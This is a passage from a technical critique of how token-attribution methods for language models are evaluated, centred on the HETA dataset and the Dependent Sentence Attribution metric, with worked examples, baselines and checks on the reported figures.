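Full HETA took 520 seconds and used 47.0 GB of memory on Phi-3-Medium, and took 310 seconds and used 24.0 GB on Qwen2.5-3B. On Llama-3.1-70B, 500 prompts of 2,048 tokens took 1,180 seconds and used 74.5 GB, with curvature computed from only the last six layers. That model's weights alone take up about 140 GB at the usual 16-bit precision, so this run must have used a compressed copy or kept part of the model elsewhere.

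The reported runtimes are too short for the algorithm as published. Masking each token separately takes 1,024 runs of the model per prompt, or about a million for 1,000 prompts. Those runs alone would take GPT-J about 11 hours at an A100's theoretical top speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Reusing the computation for the text before each masked token would save at most about half of that time, and the Hessian-vector products would add to it. Another table in the paper gives the same 455, 330 and 305 seconds for prompts half as long. The timings may still indicate how much time the approximations save, but running HETA on every token of a long prompt should take much longer than reported.

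## How curated attribution datasets are built

Researchers use curated datasets to compare attribution scores with a right answer that the builder fixes in advance, whereas removal tests compare the scores with the model's behaviour. The builder joins a passage that answers a question to an unrelated passage. In the running example, a good method should then give high scores to the photosynthesis sentence and very little to the village sentence.

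Joining unrelated texts ensures that the village sentence is no evidence about plants, but the model may still have used that sentence or ignored the other one. Builders can check for both by running the model, and the amount of checking varies considerably across the datasets below.

### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, used this design for text classifiers. They took newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews with known categories, split them into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. A classifier assigned each hybrid document a category. If it chose Middle East politics, the evidence should be in a sentence from the Middle East politics newsgroup. An attribution method got a hit if the word it scored highest came from a sentence in the chosen category.

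Where the attribution should point depends on the category the classifier predicted, and a hybrid document has no correct category of its own. The design fails only when the predicted category matches none of the ten sentences. Poerner and colleagues dropped the documents where this happened, which made up 14% to 20% of the newsgroup set and less than 0.1% of the Yelp set.

They also measured how often a random word would score a hit. The rate was about 20% with 20 newsgroup categories, but 66% to 70% with only two categories of review (positive and negative). On the reviews, gradient norms scored 61% with one type of classifier, while random words scored 69%.

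Hybrid documents keep every sentence whole, so they avoid the broken grammar that comes from deleting words. But a positive review can contain a negative sentence, and nearly always contains neutral ones. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the hit rates themselves are unreliable, but that comparisons between methods still hold. This seems about right, because mislabelled sentences lower a faithful method's hit rate without changing that of random scores on average. Mislabelling should therefore mostly shrink the gaps between methods.

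### LongRA and joined translations

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to language models. Its Long-Range Agreement dataset (LongRA) uses 15 kinds of related word pairs, with a template for each. In the template for capitals, a traveller lands in Japan, a bracketed sentence mentions a bad dream about a grandmother, and the prompt stops just before naming the capital where the traveller is staying. GPT-2 should continue with "Tokyo". "Japan" is the evidence, and the bracketed sentence is the distractor. Replacing Japan with another country makes a new item with a different answer.

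Vafa and colleagues kept an item only if GPT-2 made the same prediction with and without the distractor. This shows that the distractor wasn't needed for the prediction, but it could still have had an effect. If a distractor lowered the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.60 to 0.40 but left it the top prediction, the item would pass, even though the log-probability had fallen by 0.41. A faithful method that scores the size of an effect but not its direction would give that distractor a substantial score, and the test would count the score as an error.

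To grade a method, the researchers added words in order of their scores until a fine-tuned GPT-2, reading only those words, made its original prediction. Integrated Gradients needed 28.1 tokens on average and never avoided the distractor. The researchers' own method, greedy rationalization, at each step adds the token that most raises the probability of the prediction. It needed 7.1 tokens on average and avoided the distractor in 43% of prompts. Every method included the first word of the pair at least 99% of the time.

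A longer selection is more likely to include a distractor word, so these figures partly reflect selection length. Attention rollout avoided the distractor in only 12% of prompts here, but in 93% when Zhao and Shan graded its top-scoring tokens on GPT-2 medium. The models also differ, but such a wide gap suggests that the grading rule matters about as much as the data.

Vafa and colleagues also built a set from translations. They had a transformer translate 1,000 German texts into English one at a time, then joined random pairs of these examples, with the two German texts first and the two translations after them in the same order. Each translation came from its own German text alone, so they counted an error whenever a method selected a word from the other example. Among German words, input-times-gradient made an average of 6.25 such errors per selection, gradient norms 0.40 and greedy rationalization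 0.12.

The joined translations have an advantage over LongRA. The irrelevant German text comes after the relevant text for the first translation and before it for the second, so a method that simply favours early or late text can't do well on both.

Zhang and colleagues' prompts with a message hidden in a long text follow the same principle.

### One item of the HETA dataset

The dataset that Pramanik and colleagues built to go with HETA has 2,000 items. Each one combines material from two older question-answering datasets:

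1. Take a segment of a plot summary from NarrativeQA. It must be grammatical, make sense by itself and not refer to anything outside it. This is the distractor segment.
2. Take a question from SciQ, a crowdsourced set of science questions, along with the passage that supports its answer. The passage must contain the answer word for word. This is the evidence segment.
3. Put the plot summary first, the science passage second and the science question last, with the question's wording unchanged.
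4. Run the model and take the first token of its answer as the target token.
5. Label the tokens of the science passage that are necessary for the answer.

In the running example, the first two steps supply the village sentence and the photosynthesis sentence. The target token is "leaves", and the labels should cover at least the word "leaves" in the passage.

NarrativeQA consists of books and film scripts, their summaries from Wikipedia, and questions with answers, according to its description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues designed the questions to require an understanding of the story (*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, 2018). The HETA dataset uses only the summaries, as filler.

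The plot summary refers to nothing outside itself, so deleting the science passage can't leave a "he" or "it" in the summary without a referent. This makes the dataset well suited to removing whole passages, which is useful for the checks below.

In the workshop version, Pramanik and colleagues show a separator marker between the three parts of the prompt. If the marker is entered literally, it is a special token for Phi-3 but a few ordinary characters for GPT-J, so the models would not receive quite the same prompt. Separators can also become attention sinks, but scaling the scores over the two passages should exclude any scores assigned to the separators.

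### Labels written by language models

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking wrote the labels. Each received the instruction "Mark all tokens in the second segment necessary to correctly answer the question." The labels were meant to be as short as possible while covering the answer and any essential support, such as a unit or a defining phrase. If the answer appeared more than once, the models were to use the question's wording to choose which occurrence to mark. Pramanik and colleagues then kept only the tokens that both models had marked and matched them to the tested model's tokens. If that model's tokenizer splits "chloroplasts" into three pieces, all three are labeled.

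Answer spans average 2.3 tokens. The full labels may be longer, because they can include supporting words.

The two models agreed closely, with an F1 score of 0.91 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. F1 is twice the number of tokens both marked, divided by the total number of marks. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Together they also give a rough idea of how much text the models marked. If each marked the same share $p$ of the tokens, then

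$$\kappa = \frac{F_1 - p}{1 - p},$$

which gives a $p$ of about 18%, or anywhere from 10% to 26% once rounding is taken into account. In the 13-word photosynthesis sentence, 18% is two or three words. In a passage of 100 tokens it would be 18. So if the agreement figures cover only the science passages, either those passages are mostly very short or the labels contain a good deal besides the answer.

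Pramanik and colleagues also report that the models disagreed on about 8% of candidate tokens and had a Jaccard index of 0.84, which is the number of tokens both models marked divided by the number at least one marked. Keeping only the shared tokens therefore discards 16% of the tokens that at least one model marked, so the 8% must be a share of a larger set.

In the caption of the main table of DSA results, Pramanik and colleagues wrongly call these tokens "human-annotated". Elsewhere in the paper they state that the two models wrote the labels, but in the appendix they again describe the F1 score for alignment as agreement with human annotations. They published the same DSA results in an earlier draft under a caption without "human-annotated".

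The ground truth is open to objection because language models produced it. Two models from the same company may have learned the same biases, and taking the intersection of their outputs keeps any mistake they share. High agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than high agreement between two unrelated annotators.

Pramanik and colleagues reply that using strong language models as evaluators is now standard, but the work they cite for this is about grading chatbot answers and generated text, not marking tokens. Their better reply is an audit in which two human experts labelled 200 of the items by hand. The experts marked about 93% of the tokens in the model-written labels (precision), and those labels included about 88% of the tokens that the experts marked (recall). Recall is lower, as one would expect from a rule that keeps only shared tokens.

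These figures give an F1 of about 0.90, so the labels agree with the experts roughly as well as the two models agree with each other. The paper doesn't report how well the experts agree with each other, which would show how much better any labels could be. Even so, the audit is good evidence that the labels are accurate. I would not expect relabelling all 2,000 items by hand to change much, because the annotators would still be marking what a reader needs, without seeing what the tested model used.

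### Evidence marked by people

In other datasets, people mark the evidence. Each question in HotpotQA (2018) requires facts from two Wikipedia articles, and crowdworkers marked the sentences that supply those facts. This method doesn't require joining unrelated texts, and the evidence can be spread over several sentences. But an unmarked sentence is less certain to be irrelevant than one taken from an unrelated story, because a sentence in the same article as the evidence may still help the model.

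Poerner and colleagues argue against using human annotations to test faithfulness, partly because they are expensive but mainly because an explanation should reflect what the model attends to, not what people attend to. For example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in their newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier would probably learn to associate the name with electronics, and one attribution method did mark it as relevant in such a post, although the human annotator did not.

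Poerner and colleagues still used a human-marked set for comparison, with 188 posts on medicine and electronics, each with a list of relevant words. One method, which splits a network's memory into contributions from each word, scored 79% on hybrid documents with a classifier called a QGRU but only 36% on the human-marked words. Poerner and colleagues think the method often credited a neighbour of the right word. That error usually doesn't lower the score on a hybrid document, because the neighbour is usually in the same sentence. Randomly chosen words also score lower on the human-marked set (9% against 19%), but that explains only part of the drop.

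Vafa and colleagues made human labeling less subjective. They used passages from Lambada, a set of story excerpts in which the task is to predict the last word. One person saw the whole passage and ranked its other words by how informative they were about the last one. A second person saw those words one at a time, in that order, and tried to guess the last word. The words shown before the correct guess were labeled as evidence, so the labeled words were enough for at least one reader to find the answer.

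The dataset has only 107 passages. Kappa averaged 0.63 on the 15% that two sets of annotators labelled. That is well below the 0.89 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the scores aren't directly comparable because picking clues from a story leaves more room for disagreement than finding an answer stated in a science passage.

Greedy rationalization on a fine-tuned GPT-2 model reached an F1 of 0.35 against the human labels, and Integrated Gradients reached 0.21. Such low scores could mean that the attributions are poor or that GPT-2 predicts the last word from different clues than people do, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

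### A checklist for builders

Four design choices affect how much a score on a joined dataset can prove. The three datasets handle them differently:

| Check | Hybrid documents | LongRA | HETA dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the position of the evidence vary? | Yes, sentences are in random order | No, evidence comes before the distractor | No, evidence comes after the distractor |
| Does a filter check the model's output? | Yes, the category must match a sentence | Yes, the prediction must survive removing the distractor | None described |
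| Does a check show that the output needs the evidence? | No | No, but the answer changes with the evidence word | None described |
| Is the answer itself outside the evidence? | Yes, the answer is a category | Yes, "Japan" is the evidence for "Tokyo" | No |

When the relevant text is always in the same position, a method can gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to content. A method that favours early text would score well on LongRA and poorly on the HETA dataset, regardless of which text the model had used. In another experiment, Poerner and colleagues tested how well methods identified the word a network used to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, counting the subject as the right answer. Always choosing the word just before the verb was right 66% to 67% of the time, compared with 62% to 67% for LIMSSE, their own removal-based method.

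A dataset builder could include every item with its passages in both orders and publish the two results separately. A difference between the scores wouldn't prove that the attribution method is biased, because the model itself may use a passage differently when its position changes. Averaging the scores would still cancel a simple preference for early or late text. Publishing the score of a baseline that ranks tokens purely by position would also help.

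The missing filter for correct answers matters because the target is whatever token the model produces first. If the model answers "roots", or begins with "The", there is no reason for "leaves" in the passage to get the highest score. This could happen often, because three of the four tested models (GPT-J, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-3B) are base models, trained to continue text and not to answer questions. The published layout ends with the question, so a base model might well continue with a line break or another question.

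A builder could end the prompt with a cue such as "The answer is", as Nguyen and colleagues did with their multiple-choice questions, and drop the items that a model still gets wrong. The remaining items would differ between models, so comparisons should use only the items that every model answered correctly. The builder could instead make the correct answer's first token the target, whatever the model would have produced. The scores would then show what made "leaves" more or less likely, even if the model ranked another token first.

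Pramanik and colleagues also do not describe running the model without the science passage, although it may be able to answer many of the questions without it. Four runs per item would be enough to check: with both passages, with each one alone and with neither. A dataset builder could keep the items where removing the evidence at least halves the probability of the answer and removing the distractor changes it little, as in the invented figures from the running example. For 2,000 items, that takes 8,000 runs per model, far fewer than HETA's masking step needs.

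This filter uses removal to decide which text should receive the attribution, so some of the objections to removal tests apply to it too, though they are less serious for whole passages.

Including the answer word in the labels makes the task easier for methods that match text. A rule that gives all its weight to prompt words identical to the answer would score very well on the HETA dataset without looking inside the model. TokenShapley, which rewards only exact matches, comes close to this rule. Vafa and colleagues avoided the problem in their Lambada set by excluding passages whose last word also appeared earlier.

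The answer word is often real evidence, so the labels should include it. A builder could label it separately from the supporting words and publish a score for each. Some items could use a passage that implies the answer without stating it, and others could repeat the answer word in the distractor. For example, if the village sentence said that the protagonist "leaves the village", a method that only matches words would find two matches.

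The plot summaries are also easy to tell apart from the science passages by topic alone. A method could find the right passage by matching words from the question, such as "photosynthesis" and "plant". A second science passage, perhaps on how roots take up water, would make a harder distractor, but the builder would have to check that it contained no evidence for the answer. An unrelated story hardly needs that check.

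## Dependent Sentence Attribution, defined and calculated

Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA) grades attribution methods on the HETA dataset. It adds up the attribution mass on the evidence and subtracts the mass on the distractor. Pramanik and colleagues published two definitions that count different tokens, and the same attribution scores can have a positive DSA under one and a negative DSA under the other.

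### The two definitions

Both definitions use attribution mass scaled over the two passages, without the question. In the main text of the HETA paper, the formula is

$$\mathrm{DSA} = \sum_{i \in S_{\text{SciQ}}} m_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in S_{\text{NarrQA}}} m_j,$$

where $m_i$ is token $i$'s share of the mass. The two sets contain the "model-selected important token indices" in the science passage and the plot summary. The formula comes with no rule for selecting these tokens, such as a minimum score or a fixed number of tokens.

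It is unclear which model does the selecting. If it is GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, which wrote the labels, the second set is empty because they marked only the science passage. DSA would then subtract nothing, so it could not be negative for attention rollout, whose scores are never negative. Yet Pramanik and colleagues report a negative DSA for attention rollout. If the attribution method selects its own highest-scoring tokens, the result depends on how many it selects.

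The appendix has a more precise version:

$$\mathrm{DSA} = \sum_{i \in L} m_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in D} m_j.$$

Here $L$ is the set of labelled tokens in the evidence segment, and $D$ is the set of all tokens in the distractor segment. This version requires no selection and matches the main text's description of the dataset, which contrasts the mass on annotated tokens with the mass on the entire plot summary. Pramanik and colleagues' workshop version already included both formulas. From here on, DSA means the appendix version.

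### What each token contributes

DSA multiplies each token's share of the mass by 1 if the token is labelled, by 0 if it is an unlabelled part of the evidence segment, and by −1 if it is in the distractor. When no score is negative, DSA is a weighted average of 1, 0 and −1, so it lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 only if all the mass is on labelled tokens, and −1 only if all of it is on the distractor. The average over many prompts stays in the same range.

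Mass on unlabelled evidence tokens does not count towards DSA. If "chloroplasts" has no label, a method that puts all its mass on that word gets a DSA of 0. A method that puts half its mass on "leaves" and half on the village sentence also gets 0, although only the first method put all its mass in the right sentence.

The first term of DSA is an older metric, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls relevance mass accuracy. That paper uses it for images, where it is the share of the total score that falls on the correct pixels. *GECOBench* (2024) applies it to text. In one of its examples, the first two of four tokens are correct and a method scores the four tokens 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1, so the mass accuracy is 0.9.

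Mass accuracy already penalises a method for scoring the wrong tokens, because any mass on them leaves less for the right ones. DSA penalises distractor tokens a second time by subtracting their mass. If the fourth token in the *GECOBench* example were an unlabelled part of the evidence, DSA would also be 0.9, but if it were in the distractor, DSA would be 0.8.

The second token in that example is correct but scores zero, and neither metric penalises the method for missing it. *GECOBench* deliberately treats a method that finds only some of the right tokens as just as correct as one that finds them all. DSA therefore can't show whether a method found the labelled supporting words as well as the answer. A method that puts all the mass on "leaves" gets the same perfect score as one that splits it evenly between "leaves" and a labelled supporting word.

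### When DSA is negative

Let $p$ be the share of the mass on the evidence segment, and let $f$ be the fraction of that share on labelled tokens. The labelled tokens then hold $pf$ of the mass and the distractor holds $1-p$, so

$$\mathrm{DSA} = pf - (1-p) = p(1+f) - 1.$$

With non-negative scores, DSA is negative whenever

$$p < \frac{1}{1+f}.$$

The less a method concentrates on the labelled tokens, the more of its mass has to be on the right passage to avoid a negative score:

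| Fraction of evidence mass on labelled tokens ($f$) | Evidence share needed for a DSA of zero ($p$) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

Since $f$ can't exceed 1, a positive DSA means that more than half of the mass is on the evidence segment. A negative DSA means only that the distractor holds more mass than the labelled tokens do, so the evidence segment may still hold half or more.

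For a negative DSA of $d$, $p$ can be anywhere from $(1+d)/2$, when all the evidence mass is on labelled tokens, to $1+d$, when none of it is. So a DSA of −0.30 could mean that anywhere from 35% to 70% of the mass is on the right passage. The same limits apply to averages over a dataset.

Equivalently, if there are $s$ labelled tokens and $n_1$ distractor tokens, DSA is positive only when the average labelled token scores more than $n_1/s$ times as high as the average distractor token. With 2 labelled tokens and 100 distractor tokens, the average labelled token has to score more than 50 times as high.

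### The running example

We again treat each word as one token, so the village sentence has 15 tokens and the photosynthesis sentence has 13. We assume the labels cover two words, "Photosynthesis" and "leaves". In the table, "evenly" means every word in a sentence gets the same score.

| Where the mass is | On labelled words | On the village sentence | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for all 28 words | 0.07 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
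| 80% on photosynthesis, 20% on village, evenly | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 87% on photosynthesis, 13% on village, evenly | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| All on photosynthesis, evenly | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 50% on "leaves", 30% on unlabelled photosynthesis words, 20% on village | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| All on "leaves" | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the method puts 80% of the mass on the photosynthesis sentence and 20% on the village sentence, yet the DSA is negative. The two labelled words hold 2/13 of the 80%, or about 12%, which is less than the village sentence's 20%. If scores are spread evenly within the photosynthesis sentence, it needs 13/15 of the mass, or about 87%, for the DSA to reach zero.

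The fourth row shows the highest value that a method scoring only whole sentences can reach, if its scores are non-negative and each is split evenly among the sentence's words. Even if such a method identified the right sentence on every prompt, it could not get more than 0.15 in this example.

DSA can also rank a method above one that puts more of its mass on the right sentence. For example, a method that puts 55% of its mass on "leaves" and 45% on the village sentence scores 0.10, which beats the method with the 80/20 split. Someone who wants the exact words might prefer the 55/45 method, but someone who wants to know which sentence mattered should prefer the 80/20 method.

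The invented scores used earlier to compare sums, means and maxima also give negative DSA. "Leaves" scored 0.80 and each other photosynthesis word 0.05. When every village word scored 0.10, the labelled words had 0.85 out of a total of 2.90 and the village sentence had 1.50, so DSA is −0.22. "Leaves" scored eight times as high as any village word, but the average over the two labelled words is only 4.25 times as high, and DSA is positive only when that ratio exceeds 7.5. When the village sentence instead had a spike of 0.90 on "The" and 0.02 on each other word, DSA is −0.13. This is less negative because DSA uses only the total of the village sentence's scores, and that total is lower with the spike.

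These results depend on the number of labelled words. If the labels covered four words of the photosynthesis sentence instead of two, the even 80/20 split would score 0.05. Annotators who mark a little more text can therefore turn a negative score positive, even if the attribution method stays the same.

The choice of definition matters just as much. For the even 80/20 split, each photosynthesis word has 6.2% of the mass and each village word 1.3%. The main-text formula then gives these results under different selection rules:

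| Tokens selected | Main-text DSA |
|---|---|
| Those with at least half of the mass | 0 (none qualify) |
| The top 2 | 0.12 |
| The top 5 | 0.31 |
| The top 13 | 0.80 |
| All 28 | 0.60 |

The first rule uses the 0.5 cut-off that Pramanik and colleagues use to highlight words in their illustrations. The second follows *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, whose companion metric takes as many top-scoring pixels as there are correct ones. None of the rules gives a negative value, but the appendix version gives −0.08.

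If every token counts as selected, the main-text formula reduces to $2p - 1$, which is negative only when the distractor holds more than half of the mass. A negative DSA does not have this meaning in the appendix version, though most readers who had read only the main text would probably assume it does.

### The uniform baseline

A method that gives every token the same score has learned nothing about the prompt, so its DSA is a natural reference point. If the distractor has $n_1$ tokens and the evidence segment has $n_2$, of which $s$ are labelled, each token has a share of $1/(n_1+n_2)$, and

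$$\mathrm{DSA}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{s - n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

In the running example this is (2 − 15)/28, or −0.46. Random scores drawn independently from the same positive distribution also average this DSA, because each token has the same expected share, so zero is not the chance level. The uniform baseline is negative whenever the distractor has more tokens than the labels cover, as it almost always does when the labels cover a few words and the distractor is a segment of a plot summary.

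The same formula can also be written as

$$\mathrm{DSA}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{s + n_2}{n_1 + n_2} - 1.$$

Only the denominator depends on $n_1$, so the baseline falls towards −1 as the distractor gets longer. The table varies the length of the distractor and keeps the photosynthesis sentence and its two labels fixed. The last column gives the result for a method that scores every word in the photosynthesis sentence ten times as high as every distractor word.

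| Distractor words | Uniform baseline | Ten times as high on every evidence word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 15 | −0.46 | 0.03 |
| 50 | −0.76 | −0.17 |
| 100 | −0.87 | −0.35 |
| 200 | −0.93 | −0.55 |

The method in the last column treats each word the same way throughout, but its DSA turns negative once the distractor has more than 20 words. This complicates comparisons between short and long prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that seven existing methods gave irrelevant text a non-trivial share of the importance, and that this error got worse as prompts got longer. A falling DSA could reflect such an error or just the extra words.

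A longer evidence segment has the opposite effect. With 15 distractor words and 2 labelled words, lengthening the evidence from 13 words to 100 raises the uniform baseline from −0.46 to −0.11, because more of the evenly distributed mass falls on unlabelled evidence, where it isn't penalized. If the labels cover 18% of the evidence, as estimated earlier from the agreement between the two labelling models, and the two passages are equally long, the baseline is −0.41 regardless of their length.

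One remedy is to rescale the score, much as Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\frac{\mathrm{DSA} - \mathrm{DSA}_{\text{uniform}}}{1 - \mathrm{DSA}_{\text{uniform}}}.$$

This gives 0 for uniform scores and 1 for a perfect result. In the running example, the even 80/20 split gets 0.26 and an even distribution over the photosynthesis sentence alone gets 0.42. Both are clearly better than uniform scores, which is hard to see from the original values of −0.08 and 0.15. The correction needs only the token counts of each prompt, but it doesn't remove every effect of length. The corrected score for the method in the last column of the table would still fall from 0.34 with 15 distractor words to 0.20 with 200.

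### Negative attribution scores

The range from −1 to 1 holds only if no attribution score is negative, but Integrated Gradients, ContextCite and TDD-backward can produce negative scores. Pramanik and colleagues give no rule for handling them.

The earlier example with signed scores shows how much the rule can matter. In the photosynthesis sentence, the positive scores totaled 1.2 and the negative scores totaled −0.7. Suppose "leaves" contributes 0.8 of the positive total and "Photosynthesis" contributes 0.1. In the village sentence, the positive scores totaled 0.6 and the negative scores totaled −1.0, or −1.2 in a second version.

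| Rule for negative scores | DSA, village negatives of −1.0 | DSA, village negatives of −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the net total | 13.00 | −15.00 |
| Set negative scores to zero | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Take absolute values | −0.20 | −0.24 |

With net totals, the first version divides by 0.1, so the labelled words have a "share" of 9, the village sentence has −4, and DSA is 9 − (−4) = 13. The second version divides by −0.1, so DSA is −9 − 6 = −15.

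Integrated Gradients can have this problem even though it satisfies completeness. In one of the earlier examples, its scores added up to 2.77 over the whole prompt, but the question could account for 2.67 of that, leaving only 0.1 for the two passages.

Averaging doesn't solve it either. If the net total in the first version were 0.001 and the labelled words still scored 1.3 higher than the village sentence, DSA would be 1,300. That one prompt would add 0.65 to the average over the dataset's 2,000 prompts.

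The rule for negative scores can change the sign of the DSA even when the total is far from zero. In the running example, ContextCite's weights were 1.72 for the photosynthesis sentence and −0.34 for the village sentence. Dividing each weight evenly among the sentence's words and scaling by the net total gives a DSA of 0.44. This is well above the ceiling of 0.15 for non-negative sentence scores because subtracting the village sentence's negative share adds to the result. Setting negative scores to zero gives 0.15, and taking absolute values gives −0.04.

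For mass accuracy, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) keeps only the positive scores and describes this as necessary for using the metric correctly. The same rule seems best for DSA. It keeps DSA between −1 and 1, and it neither rewards nor penalises a method for finding that a distractor word made the answer less likely. However, it leaves DSA undefined for a prompt where no token in either passage has a positive score, so anyone using DSA should publish the number of such prompts.

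## Why some saliency methods score below zero

Pramanik and colleagues used DSA to compare HETA with nine other methods on four models. Five of the nine scored below zero on every model:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-J | Phi-3-Medium | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.41 | −0.44 | −0.52 | −0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.41 | −0.28 |
| TDD-backward | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.36 | −0.27 |
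| Hidden-state matching (PML) | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| ContextCite | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| fAML | 2.20 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.30 |
| Progressive Inference | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.40 | 2.88 |
| SEA-CoT | 2.85 | 2.92 | 2.77 | 3.15 |
| ReAGent | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.78 |
| HETA | 4.65 | 4.80 | 4.25 | 5.10 |

fAML learns its scores by masking tokens. Progressive Inference is designed for classifiers and, like TDD, uses predictions read from the middle of the prompt. For SEA-CoT, Pramanik and colleagues cite only a survey of explanation methods.

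The ten methods rank in the same order on all four models. They all score highest on Llama-3.1-70B and lowest on Phi-3-Medium, which suggests that something about the models or their answers shifts every score. Phi-3-Medium is the only one of the four tuned to follow instructions, so it may more often begin its answers with a word like "The", which has little to do with the labelled tokens.

The reported standard deviation over three runs is under 0.2, but that bound is too loose to distinguish the scores of Integrated Gradients and TDD-backward. The negative signs look more stable, since the DSA of these five methods changed by at most 3.8% of its value when Pramanik and colleagues varied the temperature and other text-generation settings.

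No value lies between −0.09 and 2.05, and every positive value exceeds 1, the maximum DSA allows for non-negative scores. The five negative values are possible under the definition, so it makes sense to interpret them as reported first and then consider how the impossible positive values affect that interpretation.

### From a negative score to a failed method

Pramanik and colleagues conclude from these scores that gradient- and attention-based methods can't pick out the tokens that caused the answer when the prompt also contains a distractor. The argument has three steps:

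1. Only the science passage contains evidence for the answer.
2. A negative DSA means that the story received more attribution mass than the labelled tokens did.
3. Therefore the method can't isolate the tokens that caused the answer.

The first step is correct about the text, because a plot summary about a village is not evidence about plants. But the conclusion is about causes, so it also holds only if the labelled tokens caused the model to produce its first answer token. Nobody has checked this for these prompts, and it would be false wherever the model began its answer with a word like "The".

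The second step follows from the definition when no attribution score is negative. Of the five methods, only attention rollout is certain to produce no negative scores. For the other four, the sign of the DSA may depend on the unstated rule for handling negative scores.

The third step is the weakest. Isolating a token means scoring it above the others, but DSA compares two totals. A method can give the labelled tokens the highest scores in the prompt and still have a negative DSA, because the many small scores in a long story can add up to a larger total.

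On the same dataset, the methods with negative DSA still found labelled tokens, though less reliably than HETA. Pramanik and colleagues also measured how well each method's chosen tokens matched the labels for the whole answer, averaged over the four models. HETA had an F1 score of 0.81. ContextCite scored 0.55 and fAML 0.56, although their DSA values differ by more than 2 on every model. TDD-backward scored 0.54, hidden-state matching 0.52, Integrated Gradients 0.49 and attention rollout 0.38. If the labels cover 18% of the science passage and the two passages are equally long, choosing every token would give an F1 of about 0.17.

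The sign of the DSA does not follow the type of method either. Of the five methods with negative scores, only Integrated Gradients and attention rollout rely on gradients or attention weights. The other three track predictions, match hidden states or delete text. HETA's attention gate is also a form of attention rollout, yet it scored 2.21 on its own in the ablation on GPT-J.

### Negative scores and the uniform baseline

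When scores are non-negative, each DSA value limits how much mass can be on the science passage. The table below gives those limits for GPT-J, along with the share assuming that labels cover 18% of the science passage and the mass there is spread evenly. The last column gives the story length, relative to the science passage, at which scoring every token equally would give the same DSA.

| Method | DSA | Possible share on science passage | Share if spread evenly | Story length where uniform scores tie |
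|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | 28–56% | 47% | 1.11 times |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.34 | 33–66% | 56% | 0.79 times |
| TDD-backward | −0.31 | 35–69% | 58% | 0.71 times |
| Hidden-state matching | −0.25 | 38–75% | 64% | 0.57 times |
| ContextCite | −0.12 | 44–88% | 75% | 0.34 times |

Under the even-spread assumption, four of the five methods put more than half of their mass on the right passage. Any of the five could have, because even attention rollout's range goes up to 56%.

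If the passages are equally long, every method in the table except attention rollout beats the uniform baseline of −0.41. If the story is at least 1.11 times as long as the science passage, attention rollout also beats the baseline. That threshold isn't very sensitive to how much of the passage the labels cover. It would be 0.96 if they covered 10% and 1.25 if they covered 26%.

Pramanik and colleagues don't publish the lengths of the passages, but their standard setting was 512 tokens. If a prompt of that size has a 100-token science passage, a 20-token question and a 392-token story, the uniform baseline is −0.76, far below the lowest value in the published table, −0.52.

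However, even a rule that favoured text near the end of the prompt would beat uniform scores here, because the science passage always comes after the story.

### Attention rollout and the order of the passages

Attention rollout has the lowest score on every model, probably in part because of the order of the passages. Each position attends only to itself and to earlier text, so from one layer to the next, attention mass can move from the science passage back to the story but not the other way.

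A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every position attends equally to all the text up to that point, so the attention weights contain no information about what the words mean. Take a long prompt that is 40% first passage, 40% second passage and 20% question, and follow the attention back from the end. If labels cover 18% of the science passage evenly, the results are:

| Steps back | Mass on whichever passage is first | DSA, story first | DSA, science first |
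|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 78% | −0.74 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 94% | −0.92 | 0.10 |

After three steps, swapping the passages changes the DSA from −0.92 to 0.10, although the attention is equally uninformative in both cases. GPT-J has 28 layers, and rollout gives attention half the weight in each, so the mass takes about 14 steps on average. With even attention and the story first, the DSA would be close to −1. The published value of −0.44 is much closer to zero, so the model's real attention must partly counteract this drift, for example through heads that give more weight to recent text.

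Attention sinks could add to the problem. If the first word of the story becomes a sink, all of its mass counts against the method. This risk depends on the tokenizer. GPT-J's normally adds nothing before the text, but Llama-3.1's normally adds a marker, which can act as the sink instead. The marker is outside both passages, so its score drops out when the scores are scaled.

Attention rollout scores only 0.05 higher on Llama-3.1-70B than on GPT-J, though the gap should be much larger if sinks were the main cause. TDD-backward, which doesn't use attention weights, scores 0.04 higher. This comparison gives no sign that sinks explain most of the result, but it can't rule sinks out because the two models differ in many other ways.

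If rollout tends to give the opening words the highest scores, that would explain why its top tokens in Zhao and Shan's test usually missed both the evidence word and the irrelevant sentence in the middle of the prompt.

### Integrated Gradients and small scores over a long story

Integrated Gradients can also give the first token a very high score, but Nguyen and colleagues found that this depends on the model. Noise is a more general explanation.

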